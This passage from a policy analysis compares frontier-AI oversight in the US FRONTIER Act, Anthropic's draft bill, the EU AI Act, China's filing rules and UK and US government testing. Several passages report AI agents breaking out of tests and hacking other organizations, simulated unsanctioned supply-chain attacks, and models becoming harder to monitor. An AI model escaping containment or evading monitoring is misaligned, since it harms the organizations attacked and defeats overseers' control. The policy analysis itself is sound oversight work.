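Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits in a year and has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Its expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

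so it passes. If five companies each released such a model and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or nearly 5 percent. Yet an IVO examining each model separately could approve all five.

The standard also gives a developer little reason to improve a model that already passes. For example, a $100 million safeguard might halve the chance of catastrophe to 0.5 percent and prevent $5 billion of expected losses, but the model would have passed without it. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would probably have required the safeguard, because it costs so little compared with the harm it prevents.

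It still makes sense to consider benefits. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers break into a hospital, but it can also help the hospital fix those flaws first. A fixed limit on danger could prohibit such a model even if releasing it made a catastrophe less likely overall. Congress could keep the flexibility to weigh benefits and also require developers to take any safeguard whose expected benefit clearly exceeded its cost.

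Estimating the numbers is harder. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were 3 percent rather than 1 percent, the expected loss would be $30 billion and the model would fail. No existing test can reliably distinguish those two probabilities for a new model. The bill also leaves open whether benefits include the company's profits, and whether to compare the new model with having no AI or with the models people already use. Two competent IVOs could therefore disagree about whether the same model passes, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

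Fathom, which supports the bill, sees this flexibility as a strength. It argues that the bill sets one public standard, lets competing IVOs improve their methods, and allows the government to revoke the license of any IVO whose work fails. This is a good answer to the concern that a statute will lock in today's tests. Companies would still have an incentive to choose a lenient IVO, but the Under Secretary could limit the problem by setting strict minimum requirements for assessments.

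### Redactions, fines and immunity

In Illinois, no official has an explicit right to read an unredacted audit report. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary and the U.S. attorney general access to the IVO's full report and supporting materials on request. The public would get a version without trade secrets or details that could endanger security. Federal or state officials who thought a redaction went too far could ask the Under Secretary to review it, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

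The text is less clear about the yearly compliance audit. One clause gives officials a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publication. Congress could easily resolve this by applying the IVO rule to both.

Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A very large developer that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe $365 million, about 22 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualified for the tier. Illinois's maximum fine is $3 million per repeat violation. Breaking an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

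IVOs face much less legal risk. If a model that an IVO assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion of property could not sue the IVO. The bill also prohibits IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting facts but sets no fine for doing so.

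There is a practical case for some protection, because few small assessment firms could insure themselves against a billion-dollar lawsuit and the pool of qualified firms is already small. The main deterrent for an IVO would be losing its license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models the IVO verified prove to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer didn't make. An IVO that expected to lose its whole business over a missed danger would have a strong reason to report any it found. The threat would be weaker if the government had licensed only two IVOs and needed both.

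### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would override state requirements for AI developers on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside assessment of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) expects the bill to override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

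The June draft covered more subjects than the FRONTIER Act's three but would have lasted only three years, whereas the Act has no expiry date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document in which Trahan's office said the draft would also override a California law requiring summaries of training data. That law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, which covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk.

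Trahan's office argued that these protections "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". A single set of rules would also save developers from answering similar questions in different formats. States would lose the power to write these rules under the FRONTIER Act, but a state attorney general who opted in could receive reports and sue developers for violating the federal law.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall as written (Bullock, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption partly addresses that objection. Its duties are also stronger than those in any of the three state laws, so states would give up less than the length of the list suggests.

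The timing is harder to defend. The bill does not delay preemption, so states would apparently lose these powers the day it became law. Developers would have another year before they needed a federal safety framework or auditor. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government licensed the first one with capacity to take on a client. California could lose its power to enforce SB 53's framework requirement a year before a federal requirement replaced it. Congress could avoid this by leaving each state duty in force until its federal equivalent began.

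A second problem is that states could not fill the gap if a future administration wrote undemanding rules. Congress could instead set a federal minimum and let states go further, but developers would then lose some of the benefit of uniform rules. The bill seems to leave state whistleblower protections in place, since it overrides rules on disclosures by developers and not by their employees. It contains no whistleblower protections of its own, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists them among the June draft's provisions.

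### Less demanding alternatives

H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, is a disclosure bill. Such a law would cost developers less than the FRONTIER Act, but it would have most of the weaknesses critics see in SB 53.

Anthropic's draft bill is a closer rival to the FRONTIER Act. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, after the company circulated it among congressional offices. The draft requires outside evaluation but gives the government much less control over evaluators and makes models harder to stop.

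| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may assess | IVOs that the government has licensed, for very large developers | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Federal standards for evaluators and safety | The Under Secretary sets and updates them | The Commerce Department has no power to set them |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review after a final order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
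| State law | Overridden on disclosure, outside assessment and incident reports | Largely the same, with an added bar on states suspending models over catastrophic risk |

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says that blocking a model would require it to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, and that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

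Hashim, who edits Transformer, reports that a court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is now.

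Bullock warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Licensed IVOs could compete in the same way, but they would have to meet a minimum standard set by the government. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve. The lack of such a system is a serious flaw in Anthropic's draft, because better tests may be developed long before Congress passes another law.

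*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defending parts of the draft. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, and that its risk thresholds came from California law. He conceded that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He also promised to revise the preemption language to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

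Mowshowitz replied that some AI disasters may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He thought it could already do so in practice, as it had with Anthropic's Fable 5, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". He would prefer a formal power with quick access to a court.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers let the Secretary suspend a model and then decide the developer's appeal. A court that must hear a full technical case before acting may be too slow to stop a model that is already helping someone carry out an attack, but under the Act the developer must appeal to the same official who ordered the suspension. A compromise would let the Secretary act immediately and require a judge to review the order within a few days.

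Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Congress could add these provisions to the FRONTIER Act without adopting the rest of the draft.

### What the companies want

Months before the leak, Anthropic's June policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said preemption of state laws should be "surgical". According to the Miami Herald, when the company released the framework, it asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. Critics of the October draft were partly holding Anthropic to this standard.

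Its chief executive went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. The FRONTIER Act already covers much of this. Its emergency powers extend to training, and its IVOs assess developers continuously, but it doesn't require evaluators to work on site or developers to wait.

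Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception for Amodei's proposals outside his company. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was trying to shape regulation for its own advantage. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, reports that Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

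Compliance costs can favor large companies, but the accusation that Anthropic wants to protect itself from competitors fits the FRONTIER Act poorly. A start-up with little revenue and less than $1 billion in AI spending would only have to provide transparency and incident reports, while the biggest companies would have the most expensive duties. Anthropic's safety critics also suspect self-interest, but they think the company wants to protect itself from the government instead.

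OpenAI also wants national rules, and published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week. OpenAI had also endorsed Illinois's audit law, so its preference for federal rules doesn't imply that it opposes outside checks. But the fight over Anthropic's draft showed that a company can support outside checks in general and still propose terms that leave the government little control over them.

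## The European Union's AI Act: documents first, access to code in reserve

Under the FRONTIER Act, private assessors would do most of the inspecting. The European Union's AI Act gives that job to officials, who can demand a developer's documents, test its models and, if they need to, examine the weights and code. The Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. By December 2026, officials could enforce its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, but not yet its requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools.

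The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. National authorities will enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems.

### What developers must write down

Article 53 requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation that covers the model's design, number of weights, training data origins, the computing power and energy used in training, and test results. The company must also tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists two further duties, to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers do not have to keep the technical documentation or inform those businesses unless their model poses systemic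 risk.

Only the training summary among these documents has to be public. Developers must give the AI Office the technical documentation if it asks. California made nearly the opposite choice with SB 53, which requires developers to publish a safety framework but gives officials little else. The public learns less under the European approach, but officials can ask follow-up questions, which makes vague answers harder to defend.

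Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, a category that normally starts at 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Developers must test these models with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

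The duty to mitigate is a loose baseline standard because the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. It still goes further than SB 53 by requiring developers to reduce any serious danger they find in a model already on the market.

### The Code of Practice and its outside evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Until formal European standards exist, a company can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to convince the Commission that it meets them.

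Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and sends the AI Office a report on each new model. The developer in the earlier example would have to explain in that report why a model that scores 40 on its biological weapons test is safe enough without extra safeguards. If the explanation were poor, officials could conclude that the developer had failed to mitigate the risk.

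The chapter also sets deadlines for incident reports. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. New York and Illinois generally allow 72 hours for any critical safety incident.

For each systemic risk, both a signatory's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test the model. A developer can go without the independent evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks the developer understands and has no reason to think unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not have other features, such as weaker safeguards, that are likely to raise the risk. A developer can also go without independent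 evaluators if it started looking early, for example with a public call, and could not find anyone suitable. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The exemption for similar models makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing product, and a new flagship model would rarely qualify. The exemption for a failed search is easier to abuse. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and a developer that offers little time or poor access may well find none who will take the job. The AI Office can question the developer's excuse, but the model may already be on sale by then.

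The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

### From a conversation to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues with developers, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". The Commission reserves its legal powers for cases where these talks are not enough.

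| Power | What the Commission can do | Condition | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and other information | The information is needed to assess compliance, or the scientific panel has made a justified request | Requests to more than 30 companies, and further ones to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Article 92 | Test a model, or appoint experts to test it | Information from the developer is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | None |
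| Article 93 | Request compliance or risk mitigation; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; mitigation also requires an evaluation that raised serious concern | None |
| Article 101 | Impose a fine | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently | None |

The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets officials request the documents the Act requires, as well as "any additional information" they need to assess compliance. If they doubted a published test score, they could ask for the test log, and the developer could face a fine for an incomplete or misleading reply.

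The European Commission's *Article 92* lets officials evaluate a model to check a developer's compliance only if the information they already have is insufficient. It sets no such condition for investigations of systemic risk. In those cases, officials usually still start with documents, but they can go straight to the model, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

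The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which left developers unsure whether it covered weights and activations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, settles most of the question. Officials may ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have, if it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

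No American law or bill described so far is as explicit about access to model internals as these rules. They would let an evaluator use nearly all the techniques that helped auditors in the experiments with planted problems, including reading activations. They also reduce the risk that a dishonest company will pass on false answers, because evaluators can ask to work on the system that hosts the model. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging the evaluators' activity, because the developer could otherwise read the test questions and train its next model to do well on them.

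The Commission can choose outside experts from a standing list, through an open call or from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it considers shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot choose or veto one. This avoids a weakness of the Illinois audit and the FRONTIER Act, under which the developer hires its own examiner.

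Under Article 93, the Commission can demand mitigation if an evaluation reveals a serious and substantiated systemic risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The text does not require a prior evaluation for these measures, even though they are harsher, but a court would expect a recall to be proportionate. A developer can instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

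The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, but the Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. The regulation sets no maximum duration for these measures, whereas the FRONTIER Act would limit a comparable provisional order to 45 days. The American order would require an imminent catastrophic risk but no violation, so a developer that had followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model might be easier to stop in the United States.

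Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It generally has five years from the violation to act, though each new investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The percentage takes over at

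€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whether it breaks the underlying rules or refuses to give evaluators access.

### Source code and secrecy for high-risk systems

Suppose a national authority suspects that a hiring tool treats older applicants unfairly. Under Article 74(12), the authority can get the tool's documentation and the datasets that the maker used to train and test it, remotely if appropriate. The Act sets stricter conditions for access to the source code of high-risk systems.

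Article 74(13) lets the authority see the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if the code is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The authority must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. In the hiring case, officials would first compare the tool's recommendations for similar applicants of different ages. If they found a gap they could not explain from the data, they could ask for the code.

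This order suits the problem, since Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries helped more than model internals in measuring such gaps. The code may show why the gap exists, but a learned rule is more likely to be in the weights than in the program that runs them. A licensed body that certifies a high-risk system can also ask for the trained model and its parameters, but again only after it has tried other reasonable means.

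Article 78 protects what inspectors learn, whether they are examining a hiring tool or a frontier model. Authorities must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, request only data that is strictly necessary, secure it against theft and delete it when they no longer need it. Experts who evaluate models for the Commission must follow the same rules, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

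A company accused of a violation needs to see the evidence, which may include another company's secrets. The implementing regulation therefore lets named outside lawyers and technical experts read the file but not share it with their client. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact a document even from them. These rules protect developers well, but they may also leave the public knowing little about an evaluation that ends without a fine.

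### The first requests

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026, and the implementing regulation took effect eight days later. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, thought they were less simple than their title suggested. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

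OpenAI and Anthropic soon received more attention because AI agents at both companies had broken out of tests that summer and hacked other organizations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said its requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

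In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declared the Act "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" was an overstatement because the high-risk requirements had not started. In early December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc (2026)) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

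Those proceedings would test how far the Act applies to a developer's internal research. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, Europe's broad inspection powers would have a large gap, because developers often use their strongest models internally before they sell them.

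### Burden, delay and too few inspectors

Companies complained early that the rules were burdensome and that guidance came late. The dates in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* support the complaint about lateness. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, guidelines on who was covered on 18 July, and the template for training summaries on 24 July. The duties began on 2 August, so developers had nine days to work with the template.

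That July, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Meta's Joel Kaplan said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed it but warned that the European rules could slow the development of AI and expose trade secrets. Mistral signed the Code despite having asked for a pause, which suggests that the largest developers find its demands tolerable, but is weaker evidence about companies with small legal teams.

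The Commission refused to postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Instead, it offered the year without enforcement, during which, EUbusiness reported, the AI Office would help developers comply, particularly those that followed the Code. Virkkunen had opposed delaying the Act but stressed that technical standards had to be ready and national authorities in place, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. In November 2025, the Commission gave way on high-risk systems, proposing to delay the rules for them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law.

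The final amendments postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, they ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. They did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

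The delay was defensible to the extent that companies were waiting for unfinished standards. But it harms people whom hiring or policing tools treat unfairly in the meantime, because the Act's requirements for those tools will not yet protect them.

Safety groups make the opposite complaint, that officials lack the capacity to use the powers they already have. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement, and urged the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. A Commission official said the Office has 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Touzet's figure is close to the size of the compliance team alone, so the two accounts differ mainly on whether the safety team counts as enforcement staff.

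A rough calculation supports her advice. If one thorough evaluation occupied five specialists for three months, ten evaluations a year would take

10 × 5 × 0.25 = 12.5 years of full-time work,

or about a third of the safety team. That is feasible for a handful of leading developers but not for all 30 or more companies that received letters, especially as the same team has other work.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Office has hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and it can also call on the scientific panel and other appointed experts.

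In an open letter in November, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. For political reasons, the Commission may also hesitate to enforce the Act. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law.

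National authorities, which will hold most of the source-code powers over high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Omnibus gives the others more time, since no high-risk requirements apply until December 2027.

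## Government testing of models before release

The European Commission can test frontier models itself but had not reported doing so by early December 2026. China has reviewed chatbots before launch since 2023, and the United Kingdom tests models that developers agree to share. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, but his administration forced two models off the market ten days later.

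### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, as translated in AGORA, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exclude research and business uses that do not serve the public directly. A company can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without a filing.

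The draft version would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before launch, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final version limits this requirement to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Providers of these services must also file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

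Translations differ on who carries out the assessment. According to the Library of Congress, providers apply to the CAC for one, while in the version published by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, they conduct it themselves. Technical requirements from 2024 support the second reading. Under AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a provider tests its own service and submits a report when it files. China's system is therefore closer to supervised self-assessment than its reputation suggests.

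A provider needs a library of forbidden keywords and banks of test questions, according to a translation of the requirements by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A compliance guide from Tech Jack Solutions puts the main bank at more than 2,000 questions on 31 kinds of risk. Providers also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Without the questions it should answer, a model could pass by refusing everything.

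Twenty-nine of the risk types involve illegal or "unhealthy" information, so the tests mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public. A service may pass because its filters work, regardless of what the model could do without them.

The provider gives its test questions and keyword list to the authorities, who could use them to repeat the tests. Provincial and then national officials review the filing, which takes three to six months according to Tech Jack Solutions. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs a simpler registration, which takes two to three months. Both durations come from a single commercial guide, so they are best treated as approximate.

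The CAC reported 748 completed filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)). By 30 June 2026 the total had reached 988, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*. That is about 40 a month in the first half of 2026, against 37 a month in 2025, so the system does not seem to be stalling. But the totals cover only services that completed the process, not applications that officials refused or companies that gave up.

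The CAC continues its scrutiny after a company completes a filing. In April 2026 it opened an investigation into data security and harmful content in AI applications, and in July it announced the first results. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* lists Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek among the companies involved in those results.

### Testing by agreement in Britain

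The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside the government's science and technology department. It has no statutory power to demand a model, so it depends on developers' consent.

Some developers have agreed to give government testers extensive access. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release with the model's cyber classifiers, separate filters that block hacking, turned off (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). This let AISI see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it, which customers can't do.

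AISI publishes short summaries and longer technical reports that name the models and compare them with earlier ones. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) showed that two OpenAI models could carry out an attack unaided on a test network AISI had built, which an earlier model had never managed. Without AISI's test, readers of OpenAI's documents would have had to take this on trust.

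That test covered only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test other companies' models too. Until it does, nobody can use the result to tell whether OpenAI's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's or Google's. AISI also cannot delay a release or order a fix. Its main leverage is publicity, and a developer that disliked a report could offer less access next time. AISI has published unflattering findings about OpenAI, which suggests that this risk has not silenced it, but a law that guaranteed access would remove the pressure to hold back.

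### A bill for compulsory federal tests

AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by agreement. CSIS reports that by June 2026 CAISI had arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release.

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53 in California, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced a bill to make testing compulsory. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

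Developers would have to take part in the program and give the Secretary of Energy any materials needed for it, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered model, even as a free download, without doing both. The fine for a violation would have no upper limit and would be at least $1 million a day, which is the usual maximum under the FRONTIER Act.

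The department would test models in secret, with attackers as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors", and give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days, it would also have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill doesn't require a model to pass its tests before release. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model even after an alarming report, because the ban applies only to developers that don't cooperate. The senators seem to have wanted to gather evidence before deciding on licensing. The reasoning behind SB 53 is similar, but SB 53 relies on company documents instead of government testing.

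The bill also gives the department no deadline for finishing a test, so a developer could not be sure when it had participated enough to release its model. It has no revenue threshold to exempt small companies. One problem the department must look for is a "loss-of-control scenario". The definition includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, covers an ordinary software bug.

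LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action on the bill after the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### A voluntary order and an export ban

The administration changed its view of testing in April 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software flaws by itself. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to an article in Just Security.

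The administration then drafted a much milder order, with a 90-day review period before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump called off the signing in May, about three hours before the ceremony, after a call from his former AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

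Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The public release could come even later.

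The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the framework.

This narrow focus follows from the order's purpose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* explains that early access should let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. It expresses doubt that this will work well, because finding flaws is often easier than getting fixes installed. A small hospital or a volunteer software project may take months to do so.

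The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fable 5 was Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026).

Export controls keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers and governments, and they can also apply when a foreigner uses that technology inside the United States. A company with millions of online users can't readily check each one's citizenship, which is presumably why Americans also lost access to the models when foreigners were banned from using them. The models became available again on 1 July.

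On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, so the request delayed that launch by about 12 days.

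A week later, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies got early access to the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

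### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. He works for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and made the same argument in its August publication *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the administration set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it.

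One ban and one requested delay are limited evidence of a licensing system. But companies get licenses because they expect trouble without them, and after 12 June every developer had reason to expect trouble. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the other side of politics, saying the voluntary program was involuntary from the start.

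Another article in Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme with no plausible basis in statute. The prediction didn't account for laws that officials could already use against a model, such as the Commerce Department's power to restrict exports, which made a new permit unnecessary.

Applicants for an ordinary license get published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, which this arrangement lacks. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain because AISI could lose its early access to American models if Washington objected.

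| | What officials can examine | Can they stop a release? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
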